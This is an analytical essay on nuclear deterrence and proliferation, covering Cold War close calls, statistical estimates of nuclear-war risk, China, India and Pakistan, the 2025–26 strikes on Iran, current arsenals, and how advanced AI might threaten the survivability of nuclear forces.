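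In 1950, *NSC 68*, a secret policy paper that State and Defense Department officials prepared for President Truman, predicted that within four years the Soviet Union would be able to seriously damage vital centers of the United States in a surprise attack. It warned that two large atomic forces might then act "not as a deterrent, but as an incitement to war."

Some American generals and admirals argued for preventive war in the early 1950s, continuing a discussion that had begun almost as soon as the Second World War ended. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes a December 1947 report by the board, headed by the president of MIT, that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini. The board wanted the United States to redefine aggression so that it could strike before an enemy inflicted significant damage. It proposed a law making it the president's duty to order an atomic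 attack in such a case, after consulting the cabinet. The Joint Chiefs of Staff put brackets around these passages when they sent the report to the White House, and left the decision to the president. In August 1950 the secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace."

Truman rejected the idea, and preventive war never became official policy. In his memoirs he wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

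Eisenhower's record is more mixed. In September 1953 he wrote privately to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that an endless arms race might force them to consider whether they had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment. Eleven months later he told reporters that preventive war was ridiculous and unthinkable, according to the newspaper report *U.S. Rejects Proposal For Preventive War*. A few years later, the U.S. State Department's draft strategy paper *Some Elements of a National Military Strategy* still allowed for "preventive war," but only if the government was convinced that an all-out Soviet attack was imminent. Striking on that condition is closer to what Schelling's armed householder does when he shoots because he thinks the burglar is about to, and peace would have depended on the quality of American intelligence.

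The theory can explain the first few of these years fairly well, because early atomic bombs were not decisive. In 1949 the Harmon Report, an American military study, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry without breaking the country's will to fight. *NSC 68* questioned whether even a completely successful atomic attack would stop the Soviet army from occupying Western Europe. That army therefore deterred the United States in somewhat the way a nuclear force would have.

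It is harder to explain why nobody attacked in the mid-1950s. By 1955 the United States had hydrogen bombs and roughly 2,400 warheads, compared with about 200 for the Soviet Union, which had few aircraft that could reach American cities. An American attack would still have been extremely risky, especially for America's European allies, but waiting meant accepting that the Soviet Union would later be able to destroy the United States.

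There are several ways to defend the theory, but each requires a concession. If a few surviving bombs were enough to deter, as Waltz argued, then large and secure forces matter much less than most deterrence theorists thought. If moral scruples or satisfaction with the world held American leaders back, the same motives could have kept the peace after the mid-1960s too, so deterrence deserves less credit for it. If the superpowers were simply lucky, they took an enormous risk for 15 years.

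But the theory never predicted that war was certain. Even if the annual risk of war were about 18%, there would still be about a 5% chance of 15 peaceful years in a row. The early years are therefore evidence against the view that an unstable balance leads quickly to war, but much weaker evidence against the view that it makes war several times more likely.

### Four close calls

By the 1970s, the deliberate surprise attack that had worried American planners in 1950 made little sense for either side. The remaining danger was that someone would fire by mistake. Jervis accepted that war could still start inadvertently or through loss of control, and at least four incidents between the superpowers show how it might have happened.

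The first came on October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American ships found a Soviet submarine, B-59, and dropped small depth charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The United States had told Moscow what signals it would use, but Soviet submariners later said the message never reached them. The crew was exhausted, the air was hot and foul, and the submarine was out of contact with Moscow. In one account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo, and another senior officer on board, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow its use.

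*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) notes less dramatic accounts, in which Arkhipov did help to calm Savitsky but the submarine never came close to firing. The versions depend largely on what a few officers remembered decades later. In all of them, the decision whether to fire during the Cuban Missile Crisis lay with a few frightened men whom their government could not reach.

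On November 9, 1979, computers at NORAD (the American and Canadian air defense command), the Pentagon and the bomber command showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. The warning came from a training scenario that had somehow got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert after about six minutes.

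Chyba and Legvold (2020) write in *Conclusion* that a missile fired from a submarine may reach its target in as little as six to ten minutes.

The best-known version of this incident probably mixes up two false alarms. In that version, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call at three in the morning reporting about 220 missiles, then a second call raising the number to 2,200. He was about to telephone Carter when he learned in a third call that the alarm was false. The November alarm happened in the daytime, so these calls more likely belong to a false alarm in June 1980, when a faulty computer chip produced random numbers of incoming missiles. If so, the United States had two serious warning failures within seven months.

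On September 26, 1983, about three weeks after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner, the Soviet satellite warning system falsely indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he said later that he had not been sure. He reasoned that the Americans would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the system was new, and the ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as the glow of rockets.

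Petrov's reasoning is evidence that deterrence helped to prevent an accident. Five missiles made no sense as a first strike because the Soviet Union could have retaliated with thousands of warheads. Five might have been a plausible first strike against a small and vulnerable force. It is unclear whether Petrov saved the world, as people sometimes say, because he had no authority to launch anything. Senior commanders would also have seen that the radars showed no missiles, and historians disagree about how those commanders would have responded if he had reported a real attack.

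Less than two months later, NATO staff officers practiced the move from conventional to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer. That year's exercise included new message procedures and periods of radio silence, which could also have been signs of real preparations for war. Soviet intelligence officers had been looking for such signs since 1981. The Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the chief intelligence officer for American air forces in Europe, noticed this but advised against raising the American alert level in response. The exercise ended on schedule.

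Historians disagree most about this case. A 1990 review by an American presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might have unknowingly put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". The board thought that Perroots made the right choice partly because he did not know how worried the Soviet side was. The historian Simon Miles concluded from archives of the former Soviet bloc that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack and that the danger was much smaller. The alert among some air units is consistent with either view.

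In all four incidents a safeguard failed and something else worked, so they can be used to argue that the standoff was fragile or that it was sturdy. Much probably depended on timing. The 1979 alarm came on an ordinary day, when an attack would have been very surprising. During a crisis, the same officers might have demanded less evidence before believing their screens. If four such alarms came at random times over 42 years, and the superpowers were in a severe crisis 1% of the time, the chance of at least one alarm during a crisis would be about 4%. The real chance was probably higher, because forces on alert move more and make more mistakes.

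### What 42 peaceful years can show

Another approach is to count the years rather than examine individual incidents. The United States and the Soviet Union went 42 years without a nuclear war, from the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 to the end of the Soviet Union in 1991. If the annual risk of nuclear war was a constant p, the chance of that was (1 − p)^42.

| Annual risk | Chance of 42 years without nuclear war |
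|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 2% | 43% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 7% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% |

Statisticians often reject a value if it would make the observed result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^42 equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/42), or about 6.9%. The peace is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with any annual risk from zero to about 7%. The chance that the risk is below 7% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely each value seemed before looking at the record.

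Someone who started by treating every annual risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely would now estimate the risk at 1/44, or 2.3%. That estimate is probably too high, because hardly anyone believes a 90% annual risk was ever as likely as a 1% risk. Steward uses a similar method and finds that the record is consistent with one nuclear war every hundred years on average.

The calculation wrongly assumes both that the risk was the same every year and that the years were independent. If nearly all the danger came in a few crises, the number of crises matters more than the number of years. Steward counts three times when nuclear war seemed a real possibility: the Cuban missile crisis, the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, and one crisis between other nuclear states. At the same level of confidence, three crises without a nuclear war are compatible with a chance of war as high as 63% in each.

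Proving that a standoff was safe would also take a very long record of peace. The standard for a reasonably safe standoff is an annual risk below one in 2,000, and showing that at 95% confidence would take about 6,000 years of peace.

Survivorship bias also affects the evidence from the Cold War. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to study the period, so anyone who can look back at it would see 42 years of peace whether the risk was high or low.

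Suppose there were 1,000 worlds with a 0.1% annual risk of nuclear war and 1,000 with a 5% risk, and that any nuclear war left no survivors. After 42 years, about 959 of the safer worlds and 116 of the more dangerous ones would remain. If people are equally likely to find themselves in any of the surviving worlds, there is an 89% chance that theirs is one of the safer ones, so the peace is still good evidence of low risk. But some people reason that survivors were bound to see peace in either kind of world, so they learn nothing about the risk from it, and the chance stays at 50%. Philosophers disagree about which reasoning is right.

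Survivorship bias is probably modest for the Cold War, because a nuclear war would have left many people alive to record it. Jervis did not expect even an all-out war to exterminate humanity. A different selection effect shapes the list of known close calls, because governments hide their mistakes. The Petrov incident became public only in the 1990s, and others may still be secret.

### Attempts to model the risk

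Since we can learn so little from counting wars, some researchers break the path to war into steps and estimate each one. Hellman did this to reach his estimate of 0.02% to 0.5% a year. He counted three events in about 50 years that could have led to a crisis like the one over Cuba, a rate of 6% a year. One of the three did, which gives 2% a year for such a crisis. He then guessed that a crisis has a 10 to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that such use has a 10 to 50% chance of growing into a full-scale war. Multiplying the low figures gives 2% × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.02%, and the high ones give 0.5%.

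The first two steps are based on only three historical events. The last two are guesses, and they account for the whole 25-fold range. Hellman also left out other paths, such as a false alarm outside a crisis.

Baum and colleagues tried to include every path to nuclear war. They describe 14 scenarios in two main groups. In one, a state chooses to strike first. In the other, it strikes because it wrongly believes it is already under attack. A state uses its weapons when its inclination to attack rises above its threshold. A crisis or a false alarm can raise the inclination, and a new leader or a new weapon can lower the threshold. They also compiled 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, including some between other countries and some after 1991.

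They did not calculate a probability, because that would require knowing how close each incident came to nuclear war. They cite one group of researchers who think that many came quite close, and Bruno Tertrais, who thinks that none has since the Second World War. This disagreement makes a large difference to the total risk. If each of 60 incidents had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance that at least one would do so was about 45%. If each had a chance of one in 10,000, the total was only 0.6%. Both an officer on duty during one of these incidents and a historian studying it later would have trouble telling whether its chance was 1% or one in 10,000.

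Nobody can therefore say whether the Cold War standoff met the standard of one in 2,000. Hellman's estimate ranges from less than half that risk to ten times as much.

None of the four close calls depended on a third nuclear power. The two governments involved had tight control of plutonium and enriched uranium, yet between them they put a nuclear torpedo on a submarine they could not contact, let a training scenario into a live warning system, and mistook sunlight for missiles. Keeping the bomb from other countries could not have prevented these errors, so limiting the number of holders is not enough to make a standoff safe.

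## What happened when more states got nuclear weapons?

The superpowers risked war by mistake while they held nearly all the world's nuclear weapons. We can judge whether more holders increase the danger by looking at the states that got the bomb later. The most useful cases are China, which American officials considered attacking before it could test a bomb, and India and Pakistan, which have fought each other since both got the bomb.

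### China

An adviser to President Kennedy recalled that Kennedy thought the first Chinese nuclear test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s." Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to trace what his administration considered doing about it. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to coerce China, including sabotage, a blockade, air attacks on its nuclear sites and a single tactical nuclear strike. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, thought open force was unrealistic, though he expected it to work better if the Soviet Union took part or at least approved.

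That July, Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow ask whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Nikita Khrushchev was not interested. He said the bomb would make China "more restrained," because the countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. In September a son of Taiwan's leader proposed a commando raid on the mainland. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could really fly that far inland without being shot down.

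Robert Johnson, a State Department official, argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, and that an attack would be dangerous and would probably fail. In September 1964 President Johnson's top advisers decided to let China test its bomb rather than make an unprovoked attack alone. The Soviet ambassador again declined to discuss joint action, and China tested its bomb on October 16.

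A limited attack could easily have missed the plant that supplied the uranium for China's first bomb. American analysts assumed the bomb would use plutonium from a reactor they believed was at Baotou, and in August 1964 they still expected no test before 1965. The bomb instead used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson had thought China might never complete. That plant had produced its first satisfactory bomb-grade uranium by mid-January 1964.

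Khrushchev's prediction did not hold up well. On March 2, 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed, uninhabited river island. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) concludes that Mao Zedong meant to deter the Soviet Union, which had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before and was building up its forces on the Chinese border. Soviet leaders saw the ambush only as aggression. A larger battle followed on March 15, and Soviet radio broadcasts in Mandarin reminded Chinese listeners of the range and power of Soviet nuclear missiles. Chinese leaders dismissed the broadcasts as an empty show.

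China's leaders stopped dismissing the threat of a Soviet nuclear attack in August 1969. That month, Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in an ambush near the border with Kazakhstan, and a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. On August 27, the head of the CIA told reporters that the Soviet Union had been asking other governments similar questions. China immediately ordered war preparations and agreed to border talks a few weeks later. Its leaders then began to fear that the talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. In October they left Beijing and put their nuclear forces on full alert. American officials found this alert hard to interpret, and Nixon was running a secret nuclear alert at the same time.

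The crisis offers evidence for both sides of the proliferation debate. Waltz expected nuclear weapons to make every government cautious, yet China attacked a country with thousands of them. Gerson finds no sign that China's own bomb made it either bolder or more careful. Still, the Soviet Union never did strike. China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, but State Department analysts doubted that the Soviet Union could be sure of destroying them all. Waltz thought a small force would deter through this kind of doubt. The analysts also thought an attack would risk a long war with China's enormous army. Mao relied on that army, and in late 1968 he said China was in a sense "still a non-nuclear power." Nobody can tell whether Soviet leaders were more afraid of nuclear retaliation or of a long war.

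China's bomb did less harm than Kennedy feared, and attacking to prevent it would probably have been a mistake. But for at least five years, China's force was small and exposed enough to tempt another country to attack it. Any new nuclear state is likely to go through such a period, and its leaders will also be new to handling a nuclear crisis.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan fought wars in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971, before either openly had nuclear weapons. Both tested them in May 1998, and they were fighting again within a year.

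In the spring of 1999, India discovered that Pakistani soldiers, many posing as militants, had occupied mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir between the two countries. India took about two months to drive them out and lost more than 500 soldiers, and Pakistan lost at least several hundred. The Indian government did not let its aircraft cross the line, although this made the fighting harder. On July 4, with Indian troops gaining ground, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington to ask for help. President Clinton insisted that he withdraw his forces, and he did.

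In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir, and a militant group based in Pakistan claimed responsibility. Indian aircraft bombed a site near Balakot, well inside undisputed Pakistani territory. The next day Pakistan sent aircraft across the Line of Control, shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot. It released him two days later, which let both governments stop the fighting. Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, wrote that he had spent a night persuading each side that the other was not preparing to use nuclear weapons.

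The crisis of May 2025 went further. After gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist spot in Kashmir, India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir that it said belonged to militants. Over the next four days, the two countries fought with aircraft, drones and missiles, and dozens of people died. According to SIPRI, India attacked air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles, but both sides took steps to avoid escalation. President Trump announced a ceasefire on May 10. Pakistan thanked him for arranging it, while India said the two armies had negotiated it directly.

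Optimists about proliferation can point out that all three fights stayed small. The 1971 war killed thousands of soldiers and split Pakistan in two, and nothing on that scale has happened since 1998. In 1999 India had strong reasons to hit back harder and a larger army than Pakistan's, so fear of nuclear war is a plausible reason it kept its aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control.

Pessimists can reply that the Kargil operation might never have happened without nuclear weapons. Pakistan's generals planned it, apparently expecting that India would not dare widen the war, and Sharif later said they had told him little about it. A small group of officers took a large risk that their prime minister may not have understood, which is close to what Sagan warned about. Accidents have happened too. In March 2022, India mistakenly fired a cruise missile into Pakistan during maintenance. It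 carried no warhead and hurt nobody, and tensions between the two countries were low at the time.

The attacks have also moved closer to the targets each side would most fear losing. In 1999 the fighting stayed in remote mountains in Kashmir. In 2019 India bombed one place in Pakistan proper, and in 2025 it hit air bases across the country. A government whose bases are under attack may not be able to tell whether the attacker is targeting its aircraft or its nuclear weapons. If it concludes that a first strike has begun, it has a reason to use those weapons before it loses them.

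Sagan expected deterrence between the two countries to break down eventually. It failed to prevent limited attacks within a year, but deterrence of nuclear attack has held for 28 years. By the calculation used earlier for the superpowers, 28 years without a nuclear war is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an annual risk of up to about 10%. It is also unclear how the crises would have ended without outside involvement. The United States had influence over both governments in 1999 and 2019, and other pairs of rivals may have no such mediator.

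### What statistics can show

Individual cases are hard to interpret, so some researchers have compared many of them. In a 2009 study, Robert Rauchhaus sorted pairs of countries, for each year from the late 19th century to 2000, by whether neither, one or both had nuclear weapons. He compared how often each kind of pair had disputes, used force or went to war, allowing for other influences such as distance, alliances and trade. War was far less likely when both countries had the bomb and more likely when only one did. When both had it, they also seemed to take more risks in minor disputes.

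Bell and Miller corrected this study's implausibly large estimate in a 2015 reanalysis. They found no significant difference between pairs of countries that both had nuclear weapons and pairs in which neither did, in either wars or minor disputes. When only one country had nuclear weapons, minor disputes were more common but wars were not. They thought this was because countries take on wider interests once they have nuclear weapons, and so have more to quarrel about.

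Bueno de Mesquita and Riker made a formal argument for proliferation. They assumed that the main danger comes from pairs of states in which only one has nuclear weapons, so giving them to the other would make the pair safer. Rauchhaus's results fit that assumption, but Bell and Miller's weaken the argument because they do not fit it, at least for war.

The main difficulty is that there are very few wars to count. Suppose that an ordinary pair of countries goes to war once in 10,000 years, and that a researcher has about 1,000 years of data on nuclear pairs, such as 36 pairs observed for 28 years each. If nuclear weapons made no difference, the researcher should still expect only 0.1 wars and would have a 90% chance of seeing none. A single war would make nuclear pairs look ten times as likely to go to war as ordinary pairs.

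The sign of the estimated effect may depend on whether Kargil counts as a war. The usual definition requires at least 1,000 battle deaths, and nobody knows how many Pakistani soldiers died there.

More years of data will not help much if most of them come from pairs like Britain and France, which would be at peace anyway. Many countries also built bombs because they feared a particular enemy, so in a simple comparison, wars caused by the rivalry could look like effects of the bomb. All of these studies measure war in general, and nobody can estimate the effect of proliferation on nuclear war from a record that contains no nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states.

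### Attacks meant to keep the number down

Governments have carried out preventive attacks, which aim to stop a rival from acquiring a capability it does not yet have. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Iraq responded by starting a larger and more secret effort to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret. Syria did not retaliate, and as far as anyone knows it never tried again.

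In a 2010 study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a government attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another country's nuclear facilities. Governments were more likely to do either when the two countries had fought before, when their foreign policies were far apart, or when the target was highly autocratic. They found little evidence that how much the attacker stood to lose, or how likely it was to succeed, made much difference.

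Iran fits that description closely. In June 2025, the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. The next day Israel began a 12-day war against Iran, which the United States joined by bombing nuclear sites. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026. President Trump gave preventing an Iranian bomb as a main reason for the war. The Bulgarian news report *МААЕ и Тръмп с разминавания за иранската ядрена програма* (2026) points out that he had claimed the earlier strikes "obliterated" the program.

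The war is not over. Qatar and Pakistan brokered a deal in June that briefly stopped the fighting, but the deal collapsed, according to Infokava's *Iran in Doha* (2026). In early December, Iran was refusing to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route, until the other side met seven conditions. The United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense," according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

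The attacks have probably delayed any Iranian bomb. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the United Nations Security Council in October that his agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites. But his inspectors can no longer account for the roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium they had measured before the first strikes. Martin, Tirone and Doyle report for Bloomberg that this is enough, in theory, for about a dozen bombs. The IAEA calls this a "loss of continuity of knowledge," according to Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?*. After so long without access, inspectors might struggle to establish whether any of the uranium was missing even if they returned.

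In November the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant since the attacks. The strikes destroyed plants that inspectors could monitor, and inspectors cannot monitor the stockpile that remains. Iran has already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb, so it could finish in a much smaller plant, which would be easier to hide.

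### Nine arsenals in late 2026

No state has acquired nuclear weapons since North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, but several of the nine that have them are adding more. The table shows how many usable warheads each of the nine had, as estimated in SIPRI's *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026).

| Country | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 |
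| China | 600 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 290 |
| Britain | 225 | 225 |
| India | 180 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 9,614 | 9,745 |

Much of the increase comes from a new assessment of Russia's forces. Excluding Russia, the total rose by 40. The world's full inventory still fell from 12,241 to 12,187, because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they have already retired. SIPRI expects the inventory to start rising soon.

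New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. The two governments also exchanged data under the treaty, and Kristensen and Korda (2026) write in *World nuclear forces* that its end has removed the official figures on which outside estimates relied. Either country could now put more warheads on its existing missiles. The United States has 400 silo-based missiles with one warhead each. If each carried several, they would become more tempting targets in a crisis, as in Chyba's example of missiles in silos.

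China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. According to Kristensen and Korda, it already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. But even if it passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either country has now.

China has not explained the build-up. *Strategic stability in a new era* (2025) reviews three possible reasons. China may fear that American missile defenses and precision weapons could disarm it, and so want a force that would survive an attack. Xi Jinping may value the weapons mainly as a symbol of power. Or China may want to use nuclear threats in a conflict over Taiwan. If survival is the aim, more Chinese warheads could make a first strike less attractive to everyone. But China also seems to be moving toward launching on warning, which would expose it to false alarms like those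 the superpowers had in 1979 and 1983.

France plans to add warheads too. President Macron said in March 2026 that he had ordered the increase and that his government would no longer disclose the size of the arsenal.

Some American allies are openly discussing whether American protection is still enough. *Nuclear proliferation gathers pace globally* (Rao, 2026) reports that Estonia and Latvia have shown interest in a French proposal to defend Europe with French nuclear weapons, and that Poland's president wants his country to pursue its own nuclear capability. Martin and colleagues report that more than three quarters of South Koreans support their country having its own bomb. In the month it went to war with Iran, the American government sent Congress a report supporting possible cooperation with Saudi Arabia on uranium enrichment. Saudi Arabia has long said that it would seek a bomb if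 Iran got one.

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in April and May 2026 and, for the third review conference in a row, failed to agree on a final document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes the main obstacle as a sentence stating that Iran can never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites. Russia, China and Iran then also blocked an agreement on how to run future reviews, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

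The treaty still binds its members even though the conference failed. The five nuclear powers it recognizes cooperated in New York to remove from the draft specific commitments to reduce their own arsenals.

### Does keeping the number down prevent war?

The record since 1945 is too short to show that nine nuclear states are safe, and it is even weaker evidence about 15. It therefore gives little support to the argument, which supporters of tight control can make, that nine states have avoided a nuclear war and it would be reckless to find out whether 15 could. Counting each state's years separately, nuclear states have had the bomb for roughly 500 years, and none has fought a nuclear war with another. If all those years were alike, this would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk of up to 0.6% a year for each state, or about 5% a year for nine. For nine to be reasonably safe by the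 earlier standard, each could contribute only about one in 18,000 a year.

Attempts to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons have led to several attacks and at least one long war. Whether a preventive attack is justified depends largely on how much danger a new nuclear state would add. Suppose it would add 0.1 percentage points a year to the risk of a nuclear war that kills 10 million people. That is 10,000 expected deaths a year, or about 300,000 over 30 years. An attack with an even chance of preventing this would save 150,000 lives on average, which could justify a war that killed 20,000 people. But nobody knows whether the added risk is closer to 0.1 points or 0.01, and at 0.01 points the same attack would save only 15,000 lives on average, fewer than the war would kill.

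An attack can also increase other countries' desire for a bomb. In the first version of the example, if the attack had an even chance of leading one more country to build nuclear weapons, the expected benefit would fall to zero and the 20,000 deaths would remain. Martin and colleagues describe a growing belief that giving up nuclear weapons leaves a country exposed. People who hold it usually cite Libya, Ukraine and now Iran, and contrast them with North Korea, which tested a bomb and has not been invaded. These examples are not clear-cut. Libya gave up equipment but never had a bomb, and Ukraine did not control the launch of the Soviet weapons on its territory. Countries with the bomb have also been attacked, as Israel was in 1973 and Pakistan was in 2025. Still, no nuclear-armed country has suffered anything like the invasion of Ukraine or the bombing campaign against Iran, and a frightened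 government may consider little else.

William Alberque, a former NATO official quoted in the Bloomberg report, fears a cascade in which South Korea builds a bomb, Japan and Taiwan follow, and China invades Taiwan before it is too late. Officials have predicted cascades since the 1960s, but most of the countries they named never built a bomb. Neither South Korea nor Japan built one in the 20 years after North Korea's first nuclear test. However, both relied on American protection throughout, and their confidence in it is now falling.

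## What would advanced AI do to such a standoff?

The nuclear standoffs between the superpowers and between India and Pakistan have lasted partly because neither side could be sure it could destroy all of the other's weapons. Advanced AI might remove that doubt. It might also give its owner such a large advantage that rivals threaten to attack the AI program, which would create a second standoff alongside the nuclear one.

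### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

An attacker who wants to avoid retaliation has to destroy the enemy's weapons, stop orders from reaching them, or shoot down whatever the enemy launches. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubt that AI will let anyone do this reliably (80,000 Hours interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, 2026).

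Missile submarines are the hardest targets. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Low-frequency sound travels far underwater, but the sea distorts it, shipping adds noise, and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help an attacker find them by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors and by steering underwater drones. The defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed just one submarine could still lose its cities.

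Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 60% chance of sinking all ten. To be 99% sure of sinking them all, it would need a 99.9% chance against each. The chances may not be independent, though, since a new detection method might reveal every submarine or none. Small forces are in more danger than large ones. Britain normally has only one missile submarine at sea, so the same attacker would have a 95% chance of sinking every British missile submarine at sea.

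AI is better suited to finding missiles on trucks. The United States probably has more satellite images than its analysts can look through, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so an AI system would have plenty of pictures to learn from. AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search. But the defender can respond cheaply by hanging nets over roads, building dummy launchers, and driving faster and at night.

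Command bunkers can lie 700 meters underground, so a cyberattack on the networks that connect leaders to their weapons may be more promising than bombing. Disabling the networks temporarily might give the attacker enough time to destroy the remaining launchers. Some states have prepared for this. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation. An attacker also can't test a cyberattack on a rival's nuclear network without risking war.

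Decoys cost less than the interceptors they use up, which is an old problem for missile defense. Even a very good attack would leave some warheads for the defense to stop. If 5% of the usable warheads that SIPRI counted in January 2026 survived, Russia would have 220 left and China 31. Whether 31 warheads would deter depends on how much damage leaders will accept, which Bundy and Brown disagreed about, but few presidents would risk 31 cities by relying on an untested system.

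Winter-Levy is less confident about a very fast advance in AI. Much then depends on whether AI threatens a country's weapons faster than the country can protect them. The country may not know that its weapons need more protection, because a rival that starts using AI to analyze satellite images gives no outward sign. For a few months or years, one side could have a real chance of disarming the other.

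### The case that a large lead would be enough

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the high cost of countering nuclear forces has protected them more than physical limits have. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and satellites with lasers could find one as deep as 200 meters in clear weather. A country with enough of both could search the oceans and have underwater drones follow the submarines it found. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could intercept the missiles that survived. No country has been able to afford all this, but Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten.

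The evidence for that figure is thin. Pimpale looks at two rocket launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48% of their money on research and development, 21 to 22% on administration and sales, and 31 to 51% on producing what they sell. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall by only a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by between two thirds and four fifths. That is possible, since a device that tells a satellite which way it is pointing can sell for over $100,000 and contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But AI would also have to replace most of the engineering at every supplier.

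Even a tenfold cut in cost might not be enough for missile defense. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, and defense becomes a bargain once the interceptor's cost falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold fall would only make the two cost the same, although a country could still win a contest on those terms if it were richer than its rival by as much as the United States is richer than Russia.

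Pimpale is more persuasive about what governments might do before anyone has such a system. A government that thinks its deterrent may soon fail has reason to build more weapons, to launch them on warning of an attack, and to sabotage its rival's AI. Merely believing that AI has made a rival's weapons vulnerable can make a government more willing to strike first. In the earlier example of two rivals in a crisis, each would strike first if it thought the chance of being attacked was above one third, but never if both sides' weapons were secure. If leaders think there is a 50% chance that AI has made the other side's weapons vulnerable, they would strike first if they put the chance of being attacked above 74%. If they are 90% sure, the threshold falls to 43%.

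A deliberate disarming strike still looks unlikely, because leaders would need to be nearly certain it would work. Launching on warning is a more immediate danger. Governments might adopt that policy even if AI never found any submarines, and it would expose more countries to false alarms like those the superpowers survived in 1979 and 1983.

### Does it matter who has the lead?

Kroenig (2021) argues in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* that nuclear powers would use new technology differently, because each would use it to pursue aims it already has. On this view, the United States and its allies would use a military advantage to defend the present international order, which benefits them, while Russia and China want to change it. If new weapons made it easier to seize Taiwan or part of Eastern Europe, Russia or China might try, and the resulting war with the United States could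 become nuclear even if the new weapons posed no threat to nuclear weapons themselves.

Kroenig cites a dataset in which the Soviet Union started 13 of its 17 Cold War crises with nuclear-armed opponents. Much like Kugler and Zagare, Kroenig argues that clear superiority is often more peaceful than equality. Kroenig recommends keeping the United States and its allies ahead and denying the technology to Russia and China.

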